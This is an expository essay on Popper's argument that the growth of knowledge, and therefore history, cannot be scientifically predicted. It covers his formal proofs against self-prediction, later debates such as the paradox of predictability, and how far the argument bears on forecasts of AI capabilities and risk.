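# Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted, and its use against forecasts of AI

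## What did Popper argue, and against whom?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a philosopher from Vienna who wrote about how science grows and what keeps a society free. He is best known for the view that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would show it to be false. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, and that since discoveries help to drive history, nobody can predict its course either. He was arguing against Marxists and fascists. Later writers, above all the physicist David Deutsch, the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani and the science podcaster Brett Hall, have used the argument against people who forecast when powerful artificial intelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

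### Historicism

Popper called his target historicism, a word that usually means something else, as Mises Wire notes in a discussion of the argument. A historicist in Popper's sense believes that the chief task of social science is to predict history, and that social scientists can do so by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends underlying events. Historicists predict the fate of whole societies and claim that their predictions are scientific. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) lists Popper's main examples as Plato, Vico, Comte, Hegel, Marx, Mill, Spengler and Toynbee. Popper objected both to those who expected progress and to those who expected decay.

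Marx is the clearest case. On his theory, as McDonough sets it out, class conflict drives every society from feudalism through capitalism and socialism to communism, and no society can skip a stage. Under feudalism the lords own the land and keep as much of the produce as they can, until the serfs revolt. Under capitalism the factory owners press their workers for more output at less pay, until the workers revolt and take the factories into common ownership. Socialism then sheds the remaining habits of private property and becomes communism, where the process stops because there are no classes left to fight. The socialist revolution should also come first where capitalism is most advanced, which in Marx's day was England. It came in Russia, and some Marxists attribute this to the unique genius of Lenin, although the theory gives individuals no such role. Marx was promising a science of history,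 and in the preface to *Capital* he compared his economic law of the motion of societies with Newton's laws of the motion of bodies.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, which Stephen Thornton revised in July 2026, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx did not hold many of the views Popper attributed to him. If Hudelson is right, Popper chose the wrong example, but his argument does not depend on any of Marx's doctrines and would apply to anyone who claims to know the future course of history.

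Popper was briefly a Marxist around 1919. In a late interview, which Masrani quotes in his essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he described the doctrine as a trap. If communism was inevitable, anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the violence that the resistance would cause, so a young man who hated violence had a duty to help bring communism about. Popper dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the people who fell victim to the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

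### From a poor method to a refutation

In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper recalls reading a paper with the same title as the book in Friedrich Hayek's seminar at the London School of Economics during his visits to England in 1935–36. He held it back because he did not want to weaken the Social Democrats by publishing against Marxism. Where they still existed on the continent, they were the only political force resisting tyranny. Hitler's occupation of Austria in March 1938 changed his mind, and the journal *Economica* printed the work in three parts in 1944 and 1945.

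Those articles attack historicism as a way of doing social science. In the 1957 preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper judged that they had shown only that it was "a poor method". This was not yet a refutation, because the goal of a poor method may still be reachable. He moved towards a refutation in a lecture at a philosophy congress in Amsterdam in August 1948, now known as "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", and in a two-part paper on indeterminism in physics from 1950. The University of Klagenfurt's *The Writings of Karl Popper* (2019) lists both. By 1957 Popper announced that he had refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". The preface only sketches the formal proof, which he set out in *The Open Universe*, published in 1982.

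### The five statements

The preface compresses the refutation into five statements. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history. (Premise.)
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, the future growth of scientific knowledge. (Premise.)
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, that is, no science of historical development that would stand beside theoretical physics and support predictions. (From 3.)
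5. Therefore historicism has an aim that nobody can achieve, and it collapses. (From 4.)

Popper argues only briefly for the first premise. He thinks that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to grant it, and it is hard to dispute. McDonough gives the example of antibiotics, which changed history in ways that nobody could have foreseen before their discovery. The last two statements give the third's implications for social science.

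Popper calls the second premise, that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted, the decisive step. Without it, a historicist could agree that knowledge shapes history, as Marx did, and add the growth of knowledge to the things his theory forecasts. If there were a law of scientific progress, the first premise would not count against historicism.

Popper first supports this premise with a remark he finds convincing as it stands: if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose somebody in 1890 had predicted the theory of relativity in full, equations included. That person would have made Einstein's discovery fifteen years early, because predicting what a new idea says requires already having the idea. The remark is much less obviously true of vaguer predictions, such as that physicists will have solved a certain problem by a certain year,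 which don't require the forecaster to know the solution. Much of the later dispute over AI forecasts depends on this difference. Popper did not want to rest the premise on the remark alone, so he looked for a formal proof.

McDonough illustrates the inference with Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that the population would soon outgrow its food supply. Malthus relied on the best knowledge of his day, but he could not account for what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. Marx's prediction had the same problem, except that the new knowledge came from his own books. Capitalists could read in them how capitalism was going to fail, and change their practices so that it did not.

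The second premise covers only rational or scientific methods, so it does not exclude a lucky guess or a correct prediction by someone with a feel for the times. McDonough thinks the argument therefore works against Marx but fails against Oswald Spengler, whose *The Decline of the West* rested on an intuitive grasp of how cultures live and die. This would not have troubled Popper, who did not think Spengler's theory worth taking seriously. But the limit matters when the argument is used elsewhere, because the argument counts against a forecaster's claim to scientific authority without showing that the forecast is false.

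### What the argument leaves standing

Popper limits the argument's scope right after the five statements. He writes that it does not refute every kind of social prediction. An economist can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough imagines a precisely described American economy and a precisely described tax cut, from which an economist might predict growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. The five statements are compatible with such a prediction. They rule out only the prediction of historical developments, to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

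This last phrase turns the third statement, that the future course of history is unpredictable, into a matter of degree. Demographers can estimate well how many twenty-year-olds a country will have in ten years, because the number depends mostly on births that have already happened. What those people will do for a living depends far more on inventions that nobody has made yet, so Popper's argument applies strongly to that question and hardly at all to the first. Popper defends the qualified version, so that is the one to test. Anyone who cites him for the claim that "the future is unpredictable" has dropped the condition that makes the claim plausible.

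### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper sets out the historicists' answer in *The Poverty of Historicism*. They argue that if astronomers can predict eclipses long in advance, sociologists should be able to predict revolutions. They admit that there will never be a calendar of social events as exact as a nautical almanac. But they think that their forecasts, which Popper calls "large-scale forecasts", are important enough to make up for being vague about details and timing.

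As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Popper began his reply by saying that scientific predictions are typically conditional, with the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". He called an unconditional prediction, "Y will take place", a prophecy. Eclipse forecasts are legitimate prophecies in this sense, but astronomers have to derive them from conditional predictions. The laws of motion and gravitation imply that if the sun, the earth and the moon have certain positions and velocities today, the moon will cover the sun on a certain later date. Astronomers observe that the bodies do have those positions and velocities, so they can predict the date of the eclipse unconditionally.

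The derivation is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing will interfere in the meantime. This assumption is safe for the solar system, because empty space isolates it from everything else and its motions repeat. Popper argues that long-term prophecies are possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and few natural systems are. A modern society is open to outside influences, changes quickly, and does not move in cycles. The success of astronomers therefore gives no reason to expect success from prophets of revolution, who do not derive their forecasts from conditional laws and could not do so.

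Having many orbits to study helps astronomers, but human history has happened only once. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Popper compares the historicist to an observer who has only ever seen one caterpillar. However carefully he watches it, he will not learn that it will become a butterfly.

### Laws and trends

Popper's complaint is that historicists have only trends and mistake them for laws. The two differ in logical form. A law is a universal statement that whenever and wherever certain conditions hold, a certain result follows. A statement of a trend describes only how something has risen or fallen in a certain place over a certain period. Laws allow predictions, and Masrani's example is the return of Halley's Comet in the middle of 2061. Despite its name, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a trend.

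Popper argued that a trend lasts only while the conditions behind it last, so it has to be explained before anyone can rely on it. He did not deny that trends exist or that they are worth knowing about. If population has grown for centuries, one has to ask what kept it growing and whether that will continue. Historicists skip this question and treat the trend as if it needed no conditions, which Popper called believing in "absolute trends". The poverty in the book's title is a poverty of imagination, because historicists reproach other people for failing to imagine change but cannot themselves imagine "a change in the conditions of change".

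The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither conditional nor unconditional predictions can rest on trends. A milder reading seems closer to Popper's own reasoning. Someone who knows what conditions sustain a trend can make the conditional prediction that it will continue if they do. The mistake is to predict that the trend will continue without stating those conditions.

This objection and the one from eclipses predate the five statements and do not depend on them. A trend can break for reasons unrelated to discovery, such as a drought or a war. So a critic who rejects the claim that future knowledge is unpredictable must still answer Popper's case against extrapolation, and one who accepts the claim has two separate reasons to doubt the same forecast.

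### Prophecy and technological prediction

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper also distinguishes two kinds of prediction by their purpose. A prophecy, such as a meteorologist's warning that a typhoon is coming, tells people about an event they cannot stop, but it may give them time to take shelter. What Popper calls a technological prediction tells people what they must do if they want a certain result, such as how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon. An engineer can give this advice without predicting whether or when a typhoon will come, and people can test it by building.

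Popper thought social scientists should work like engineers. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a government cannot introduce tariffs on farm produce and reduce the cost of living at the same time. A minister can learn from this that two of his aims conflict, but not what the government will do next year. Experience could also show the hypothesis to be wrong. Popper's preference for small, correctable reforms, which he called piecemeal engineering, fits this view of prediction. A historicist who believes the large outcome is already settled has much less use for such advice. On that view, politics can only lessen the "birth pangs" of what is coming anyway, to use a phrase of Marx's that Popper liked to attack.

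### The forecasts of AI at issue

Popper's argument bears on predictions about AI because AI is a product of growing knowledge, and because many forecasters expect it to change society more than anything before it. The most modest kind is the capability forecast, a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as write a certain sort of program without help, but not of how they will do it. Other forecasters give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions of AGI vary, and the predicted dates vary with them. Masrani's own example goes further. He says the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to arrive around 2040 to 2050. Some forecasters also estimate the probability of catastrophe, usually as a percentage chance that AI will cause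 human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which people in the field call an existential risk. That probability depends on what researchers will learn about building AI and making it safe, and on how governments and companies respond, so of all these forecasts it comes closest to a prediction of the course of history.

Not all of these forecasts are prophecies. Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave the example in his exchange with Masrani that if Moore's law continued, a computer with the processing power of a brain would cost a certain amount after a certain number of years. Popper allowed conditional predictions like this one. A forecaster who drops the "if" needs some reason to think that the conditions behind the trend will last.

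## Can it be proved that future knowledge is unpredictable?

Popper defended his second premise, that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods, in two ways. He remarked that we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow, which is close to a tautology. He also gave a formal proof that no predictor can predict all of its own future results. The proof is more interesting, but it is too weak to establish the premise.

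### The one-line argument

Suppose K₀ is everything people know today and K₁ is everything they will know in a year. Future knowledge, in Popper's sense, is whatever belongs to K₁ but not to K₀. Nobody has any of it today, just as nobody today owns a car that they will first own tomorrow. This follows from how Popper uses the words, so no fact about science could make it false.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares the remark to a professor warning students before an exam that they won't know some of the answers, because it is impossible to know the right answer to a question you don't know the right answer to. That reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions, just as the remark does not show that K₁ will contain anything new. The comparison is a little unfair to Popper, who made his claim conditional on knowledge growing, which hardly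 anyone doubts.

More seriously, the tautology does not rule out vaguer predictions, which say that people will have solved a problem but not how. Mises Wire gives the example of television, which some people predicted at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make one.

Popper was more careful in *The Open Universe*. According to *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* (Baczyński 1999), a Polish study of his case against determinism, he took predicting the growth of knowledge to mean predicting that scientists will accept theories they do not accept now or have never heard of. Merely having the idea doesn't count as growth, since many "new" ideas are old. Mathematicians knew the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Somebody who predicted in 1980 that they would one day accept it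 as proved would have been right, but could not have deduced this from anything known then without a proof of the theorem, and with a proof mathematicians could have accepted it in 1980. The tautology does not settle whether the predictor could have had good evidence short of a proof.

### What Popper means by a scientific prediction

Popper published the formal argument in "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950) and again, in a different form, in sections 20 to 24 of *The Open Universe*. The book came out in 1982, but its text was final by 1962, according to the biologist John Maynard Smith's review in the *London Review of Books*. Both works argue mainly against determinism, and the case against historicism is a by-product.

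The determinist picture comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all bodies at one moment, and could calculate the whole future from them. Nobody can test a claim about such a being, because it needs unlimited information and perfect measurements. Baczyński explains that Popper therefore replaced it with a "predictor", a machine or a scientist that is part of the physical world, obeys its laws and measures with finite precision. The predictor's task is to calculate, to a specified precision, what will happen in a sufficiently isolated system at a chosen moment. It deduces this from universal laws and initial conditions, which describe the system's state at the start. Popper defines "scientific" determinism as the claim that, for every such task, somebody could in principle build a predictor to carry it out.

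In the book Popper adds a principle of accountability. Scientists must be able to calculate in advance how precisely they have to measure the initial conditions to get a prediction of the required precision. If an astronomer wants to predict a planet's position next year to within a thousand kilometres, he must be able to work out how accurately to measure its position today. Without this principle a determinist could excuse any failed prediction by blaming the measurements. The physicist Mendel Sachs objected that, given human limitations, physicists never satisfy the principle, so it has no place in a definition of determinism. If Sachs is right, Popper's "scientific" determinism is false even without the proof, and few people need to hold the doctrine that the proof refutes.

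The standard is high. No one who forecasts elections, harvests or inventions claims to deduce the result from laws to any desired precision, so even a flawless proof that nobody can meet the standard would not affect most actual forecasting.

### The three arguments of 1950

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) identifies three separate arguments in Popper's 1950 paper, all meant to show that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future.

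One argument is that a predictor cannot fully describe its own act of describing. Popper later gave the example of a man drawing a plan of the room he is sitting in. Because the plan is in the room, a complete plan would have to show itself, including the stroke the man is making at that moment. But drawing that stroke takes another stroke, which the plan would also have to show. Likewise, a predictor that has to describe everything around it, including its own latest description, always has something left to describe.

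Another argument uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagines asking a computer on Monday whether it will be able to determine on Tuesday if the information it then holds is consistent. The computer cannot determine this on Tuesday, and Popper infers that on Monday it cannot predict whether it will be able to. Rummens and Cuypers reply that somebody could build a predictor that prints an error message instead of answering mathematical questions. Printing an error message is a physical event, which the computer could predict on Monday.

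The remaining argument is that a predictor cannot hold enough up-to-date information about itself. To record the state of all its memory cells, it would need further cells, whose state would also have to be recorded. Some self-description is possible, since programmers can write a program that prints its own complete text. But that text stays the same while the program runs, whereas the machine's state changes with every step, including the steps it takes to record its state.

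Rummens and Cuypers find the three arguments "not fully convincing", and they think Popper seems to admit as much. They object that the drawing argument and the memory argument both depend on the predictor's finite capacities. They ask whether prediction would fail even for a predictor with unlimited memory, perfect measurements and as much computing power as it needs.

Every actual forecaster is finite, so this is an odd reason to set the two arguments aside if we are interested in actual forecasts. Their importance is limited because they rule out so little. The man in the room can't draw his latest stroke, but he may draw the walls, the door and the furniture correctly, and those are usually what people want from a plan.

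### From a calculating machine to a society

*The Open Universe* argues from the impossibility of self-prediction, in steps that Baczyński sets out. A scientist who cannot predict what he will know tomorrow cannot predict what he will do with that knowledge, and so cannot predict the parts of his surroundings that his actions will change. For any predictor inside the world, then, there are events it cannot predict to every required precision, so "scientific" determinism is false. This would hold even if the laws of nature were as deterministic as Newton's.

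*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* notes that Popper credited the technique of the proof to a personal communication from Alan Turing around 1950. In his 1957 preface, Popper says the result covers both human scientists and calculating machines. He adds that, because the argument is purely logical, it applies to predictors of any complexity, including a "society" of interacting predictors. This extension lets him apply the argument to human history and conclude that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

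Two predictors that divide the work by predicting each other form a larger predictor with the same difficulty. Each one's future results would depend partly on the predictions it received, so the pair would have to predict those as well. I see no gap in Popper's reasoning here, but the claim he has extended is about complete self-prediction. One member of a society can still predict another's knowledge very well. For example, a teacher in September has a fair idea of what her pupils will know about fractions by June.

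The philosopher W. B. Gallie objected that a system may be determined even if nobody can calculate its future in time. After an event, a sufficiently full description of the system's earlier state would still entail that the event had to happen. Popper accepted this, but answered that he had refuted only "scientific" determinism, and with it the belief that we can keep improving our predictions as much as we like.

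Anthony O'Hear, who wrote a book on Popper, raised an objection that matters more for forecasting. He pointed out that Popper's reasoning applies to knowledge about one's own knowledge, not to knowledge about the world. Popper could reply that a society's future results include its discoveries about the world, so a society that cannot predict its results cannot predict its discoveries. But the proof shows only that no society can predict all of its future results. There must be at least one it cannot predict, which need not be a cure for a particular disease. To show that nobody can predict the content of any new discovery, Popper has to rely on the tautology, which he could have done without the proof.

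### A system that defies its forecaster

Rummens and Cuypers give a cleaner argument that prediction from inside the world has limits, which they call the paradox of predictability. They developed it from a debate among Popper's successors in the 1960s and 1970s.

Suppose a predictor has to forecast how a woman will vote in a referendum. Her vote, A, will be either 0 or 1. At a fixed time before the vote the predictor prints its prediction, P, on a slip of paper. The prediction succeeds if

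P = A.

Now suppose that the woman sees the slip, and that she always does the opposite of what anyone predicts she will do. Then

A = not-P.

Putting the two together gives

P = not-P,

which neither number satisfies. If the slip reads 0 she votes 1, and if it reads 1 she votes 0. More information about the woman does not help, and neither does a faster computer. Rummens and Cuypers allow the predictor infinitely precise data and unlimited calculating power, and it still cannot print the right number.

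Defeating a predictor does not require free will. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton and describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59, a superintelligent predictor must press a red or a blue button to record which bulb will light at noon. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb, so the prediction is always wrong.

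The example also doesn't show that the future is open. If the predictor's makers have set it to print 0 whenever it finds no solution, the woman will certainly vote 1. Anyone who understands the arrangement can work this out. Even the predictor can calculate it, but it can't print 1 without making 1 false. Rummens and Cuypers explain this by counting equations. The laws of nature and the initial conditions fix both P and A. Requiring P to equal A adds a third condition on only two unknowns, and nothing guarantees that the world satisfies it. An observer outside the universe would make his own prediction, P*, which is not an event in that universe and does not affect the vote. He has three unknowns for three equations, so he can always set P* = A. Here he would find P = 0, A = 1 and P* = 1.

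A prediction therefore fails when it is announced to somebody who is able and determined to falsify it. Popper called the wider phenomenon, the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, the Oedipus effect. A prediction can have this influence and still be true. Rummens and Cuypers mention a fatalist who always does what people predict, so that any prediction he hears comes true. They think that most cases in which an action depends on the prediction have no solution, but this seems too pessimistic for questions that allow more answers than yes or no. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a share p of voters will vote yes, and that the forecast puts some people off, so that the actual share is 0.6 − 0.2p. If the pollster publishes 50 per cent, the actual share is 0.6 − 0.1, or 50 per cent, so the forecast is exactly right even though voters reacted against it. Whenever the actual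 share changes continuously with the published one, with no sudden jumps, there is at least one figure that the pollster could publish and be right.

### Scriven and the race to calculate

The philosopher Michael Scriven had published an earlier version in 1965, without the slip of paper. In his version, the person has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor. She works out what the predictor will conclude and then does the opposite. Scriven inferred that human behaviour has an "essential unpredictability".

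According to Rummens and Cuypers, David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the result depends on how fast the two sides can calculate. The predictor calculates that the woman will vote 0. She reproduces this calculation and decides on 1. If the predictor has time, it anticipates her change of mind and revises its prediction to 1, and if she has time, she anticipates the revision. Whoever takes the last step before time runs out wins. On this view, a person whom one predictor fails to predict may still be predictable by a faster one, which falls short of essential unpredictability.

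Rummens and Cuypers answer that for any given predictor we can imagine a faster opponent, which is enough to show that no predictor can succeed against every opponent. They also make relative speed irrelevant by requiring the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed time that leaves the opponent time to react. I think this answer succeeds for their own version, where the woman reads the slip. It does not support Scriven's conclusion, and they don't intend it to. Scriven inferred that the available information implies either a false prediction or none, but in a deterministic world the information does imply what she will do. The predictor cannot state that implication without changing the facts, and the same would be true if a box with two bulbs took her place.

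### Predicting oneself

A predictor can often avoid the paradox by keeping its prediction secret. If it seals the prediction in an envelope that the woman opens after the vote, the prediction may well be correct. Takács objects that this works only when the predictor is predicting someone else, because nobody can hide a prediction from himself.

Her example, adapted from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, is a man called Peter whose brain works as mechanically as a clock. A computer measures the complete state of his brain and deduces from it and the laws of nature that he will make a certain decision. Peter reads the result on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the computer's premises are out of date. The computer can start again from the new state, but reading the new result will change his brain again, so Peter never has a prediction based on his current state.

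This shows that Peter has no guarantee of success, but it doesn't show that he must fail. Takács writes that Peter can always contradict the prediction, but he may choose not to. If the computer predicts that he will have coffee with his breakfast, and he likes coffee and has no wish to contradict the prediction, learning of it will change the state of his brain without changing his breakfast.

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers has made the logical point more rigorously. According to Takács, Gijsbers (2023) derives the paradox from Turing's theorem about the halting problem, which fits well with Popper's credit to Turing. Suppose a program could determine, for any program and any input, whether that program would eventually stop or run for ever. One could then write a contrary program that applies this test to itself. It would run for ever if the test predicted that it would stop, and stop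 if the test predicted that it would run for ever. The test would always be wrong about the contrary program, so no such test can exist. Gijsbers concludes that even a disembodied predictor would fail, provided that the universe contains a machine able to run the same procedure and do the opposite of what it predicts. Rummens replied in 2024 that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents.

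The theorem rules out only a method that works in every case, whoever is right about disembodied predictors. Programmers often prove that particular programs will stop.

### What remains predictable

Rummens and Cuypers argue that even if every prediction is a physical event with effects of its own, we can still make predictions because we can often neglect our own influence. An astronomer's calculations exert a tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter, but he can ignore it and still predict the planet's orbit. An observer on another planet who watched humanity through a telescope and never got in touch could ignore his influence on us in much the same way. None of these arguments prevents him from predicting our discoveries, although he would have to know their content before we did.

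People who forecast human affairs are less detached, but they seldom attempt anything like complete prediction. They say roughly when something will happen, or which of two results is more likely. Proofs that nobody can predict everything exactly do not rule out such partial, approximate and probabilistic predictions.

Most of the limits that trouble forecasters in practice are ones that Rummens and Cuypers assume away. Popper used some of them as additional arguments from physics. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard had shown in 1898 that in some simple mechanical systems the smallest error about the starting point can grow until long-run prediction is worthless. And according to special relativity, no signal travels faster than light, so a predictor cannot yet have heard of everything that will affect a distant future event. Poor data, limited time and a shortage of computing power are further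 reasons to expect long-range forecasts to be bad. But all these limits make forecasts worse by degrees. They don't make prediction logically impossible beyond some point, and a forecaster with better data and a larger computer can reduce their effect.

### Could a machine compute next year's discoveries?

Even a very large computer would not escape Popper's argument. Suppose that somebody builds a machine that works out today, in full, the theories that scientists would otherwise find next year. The machine would have made next year's discoveries this year rather than predicted them. If its owners publish the results, scientists will spend next year discovering other things, which the machine would also have to work out, and the same question arises for those. The tautology survives, but it places no limit on how soon a discovery can come, so it does not rule out a machine that does a century's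 research in an afternoon.

If the owners keep the results secret, they can predict the growth of other people's knowledge in detail. Something similar happened at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, where the mathematician Clifford Cocks devised an encryption method in 1973. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the same method independently and published it a few years later, while GCHQ kept its own discovery secret until 1997. In 1974 Cocks could have predicted the content of their discovery exactly, but he could not have predicted a method that nobody had yet thought of.

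The machine cannot have its results before it produces them either. Suppose its owners set it to calculate more digits of π than anyone has calculated before. They know the method and can estimate fairly well when the machine will finish. They also know that the last digit will be one of ten, but to find out which, they must either wait for the calculation or discover a shortcut, which would give them the digit sooner. So they can predict that they will know the last digit by Friday without being able to predict what it is. For most scientific problems, nobody has a method that is certain to work, so the date of a solution is much harder to estimate. This is because evidence about the date is lacking, and predicting it would involve no contradiction.

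## Does it follow that history cannot be predicted?

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration of Popper's one-line argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), and credited the example to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre infers that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because predicting it involves spelling it out.

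MacIntyre says "radically" because people imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. Anyone who knows what birds and machines are can put the two together, so on his view a flying machine is new but not radically new. He is interested in predictions that have rational grounds, and he adds that Jules Verne predicted aeroplanes only in the sense that Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, did.

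The wheel may not pass his test. People who had moved heavy loads on rolling logs already had a good part of the idea, and if most inventions are combinations of familiar things, the argument covers few of them. The Stone Age forecaster could also have made a less specific prediction without inventing the wheel, for instance that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. Whether history is unpredictable depends on how much of it such general predictions can cover.

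### Six predictions about knowledge

Someone might try to predict at least six things about knowledge. The examples below are ones a physicist might have given in 1932, before anyone knew how to release energy from atoms on a useful scale.

| Prediction | Example from 1932 | Does Popper's argument rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a new idea | Neutrons from one split nucleus will split others | Yes |
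| That people will answer a stated question | Physicists will find out whether atoms can supply useful power | No |
| Which answer they will reach | They will find that atoms can | No, though conclusive evidence would already be the discovery |
| When they will reach it | They will know by 1945 | No |
| The overall rate of discovery | Physicists will report more results every year until 1945 | No |
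| The social effects | Atomic power will put coal miners out of work | Only where the effects depend on ideas nobody has yet |

Only predicting the content of a new idea leads to a contradiction. Someone who asks a yes-or-no question already knows both possible answers, so they can predict the right one without any new concept, and they may have good evidence for it that falls short of proof. But the answer to an open question, such as what causes a disease, may involve a kind of organism that nobody has thought of, and predicting that answer would mean predicting the content of a new idea.

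Nobody can predict that a question will be answered until someone can also state the question. In 1850 nobody could have predicted that biologists would find the structure of DNA, because nobody had heard of DNA. Some of the most important discoveries answer questions that did not exist a generation earlier. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally injected some hens with a weakened culture. They fell ill but recovered, and a fresh culture strong enough to kill other hens then did them no harm. This result led him to ask how weakened germs protect against disease.

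People easily confuse predicting the content of future knowledge with predicting that something will exist. Anthony O'Hear, who objected to Popper's formal proof, accepts the informal argument in a preface to the essay collection *Karl Popper*. He writes that if we knew what technology would be available in twenty-five years, we could have it now. That is true of somebody who knows how the technology will work. But when President Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the moon by the end of the decade, his engineers had reasons to think it could be done, even though they could not have done it that year. O'Hear's example of the internet is more persuasive. He says that when the collection first came out, in 1995, its contributors did not know how the internet would develop over the next quarter of a century. The internet already existed, so the developments they could not foresee were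 mostly the uses people would invent for it and the effects of those uses on society.

MacIntyre argues separately that nobody can predict which stated mathematical questions will be answered. He imagines a computer program that uses information about the state of mathematics, its history and the talents of living mathematicians to identify some unproved statements that somebody will prove within ten years. He thinks the program would have to contain a procedure for telling provable statements from the rest. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. MacIntyre concludes that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic.

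This does not follow, because Church's theorem, like Turing's theorem about programs that stop, rules out only a method that works in every case, and MacIntyre asks the program to pick out only some statements. Like a good editor of a mathematics journal, the program could choose problems on which mathematicians have been making steady progress, and it would often be right and sometimes wrong.

MacIntyre accepts predictions of the rate of discovery. He agrees that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely, and he thinks that researchers since Francis Galton have explained fairly well why some periods produce more discoveries than others. But we may learn little about history from a forecast of the rate. A count of published papers gives relativity the same weight as a less important result, such as a slightly better measurement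 of the density of lead.

### Three cases from science

In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his table of the known elements to describe three elements that nobody had found. He predicted that the one below silicon would have an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler discovered that element, germanium, in 1886. Its atomic weight is 72.6 and its density is 5.3.

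A defender of Popper can say that Mendeleev had already made the discovery, because the properties of germanium followed from his periodic law and so were present knowledge in 1871. This saves the argument but weakens it, because it allows one man with a good theory to state in detail what other chemists will accept fifteen years later. The things Mendeleev missed fit Popper's view better, because he could fill gaps in the scheme he had but could not predict the next one. His table had no column for the noble gases, and chemists added one only after Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay found argon in 1894. He also could not say why the properties of the elements repeat, which physicists later explained with electrons and quantum theory.

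The search for the Higgs boson shows that scientists can sometimes predict when they will answer a question without knowing what the answer will be. Several physicists proposed the mechanism behind this particle in 1964. Later physicists worked out that the existing theory gave impossible results at high energies, including probabilities above 100 per cent, unless the particle or something else prevented this. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider to reach those energies. The builders could therefore predict that they would find out whether the particle existed, and roughly when, although a fault in 2008 delayed them by more than a year. They could not be sure of the answer, and Stephen Hawking bet a hundred dollars that they would not find the particle. CERN announced the discovery in July 2012. The theory had not fixed the particle's mass, so physicists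 had to learn that from experiment too.

These forecasts worked because people knew from theory where to look. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had no such theory in September 1933, when he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, was annoyed by it, and within weeks thought of a chain reaction. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain the reaction. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei could split, and a team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

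Rutherford could state the question, so he did not contradict himself by predicting the answer. But his evidence covered only the known ways of breaking up atoms, which used far more energy than they released, while his forecast covered every method anyone might ever devise. A forecast that people will never manage something needs a reason that applies to methods nobody has thought of yet. Physicists can predict that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine because the conservation of energy rules out every design. Szilard's claim was easier to support, since he needed only one method that worked.

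### The gap in the inference

Popper's first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. He needs more than that to conclude that nobody can predict history. Let *H* be some historical outcome, *C* the present conditions that people can find out about, and *D* the discoveries still to come. Then

H = f(C, D).

Suppose that nobody can know *D*. This makes *H* unknowable only if different possible discoveries would lead to different outcomes. If *f*(*C*, *D*) is the same for every discovery that might reasonably be made, a forecaster can predict *H* without knowing *D*.

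MacIntyre overlooks this when he discusses computers. He says nobody could rationally have predicted the theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, so nobody could have predicted the work on computing machines that depended on it. But Konrad Zuse finished a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently without having heard of Turing's paper. Some later work did depend on Turing, but people would probably have had computers by the middle of the century even if he had never worked on the subject.

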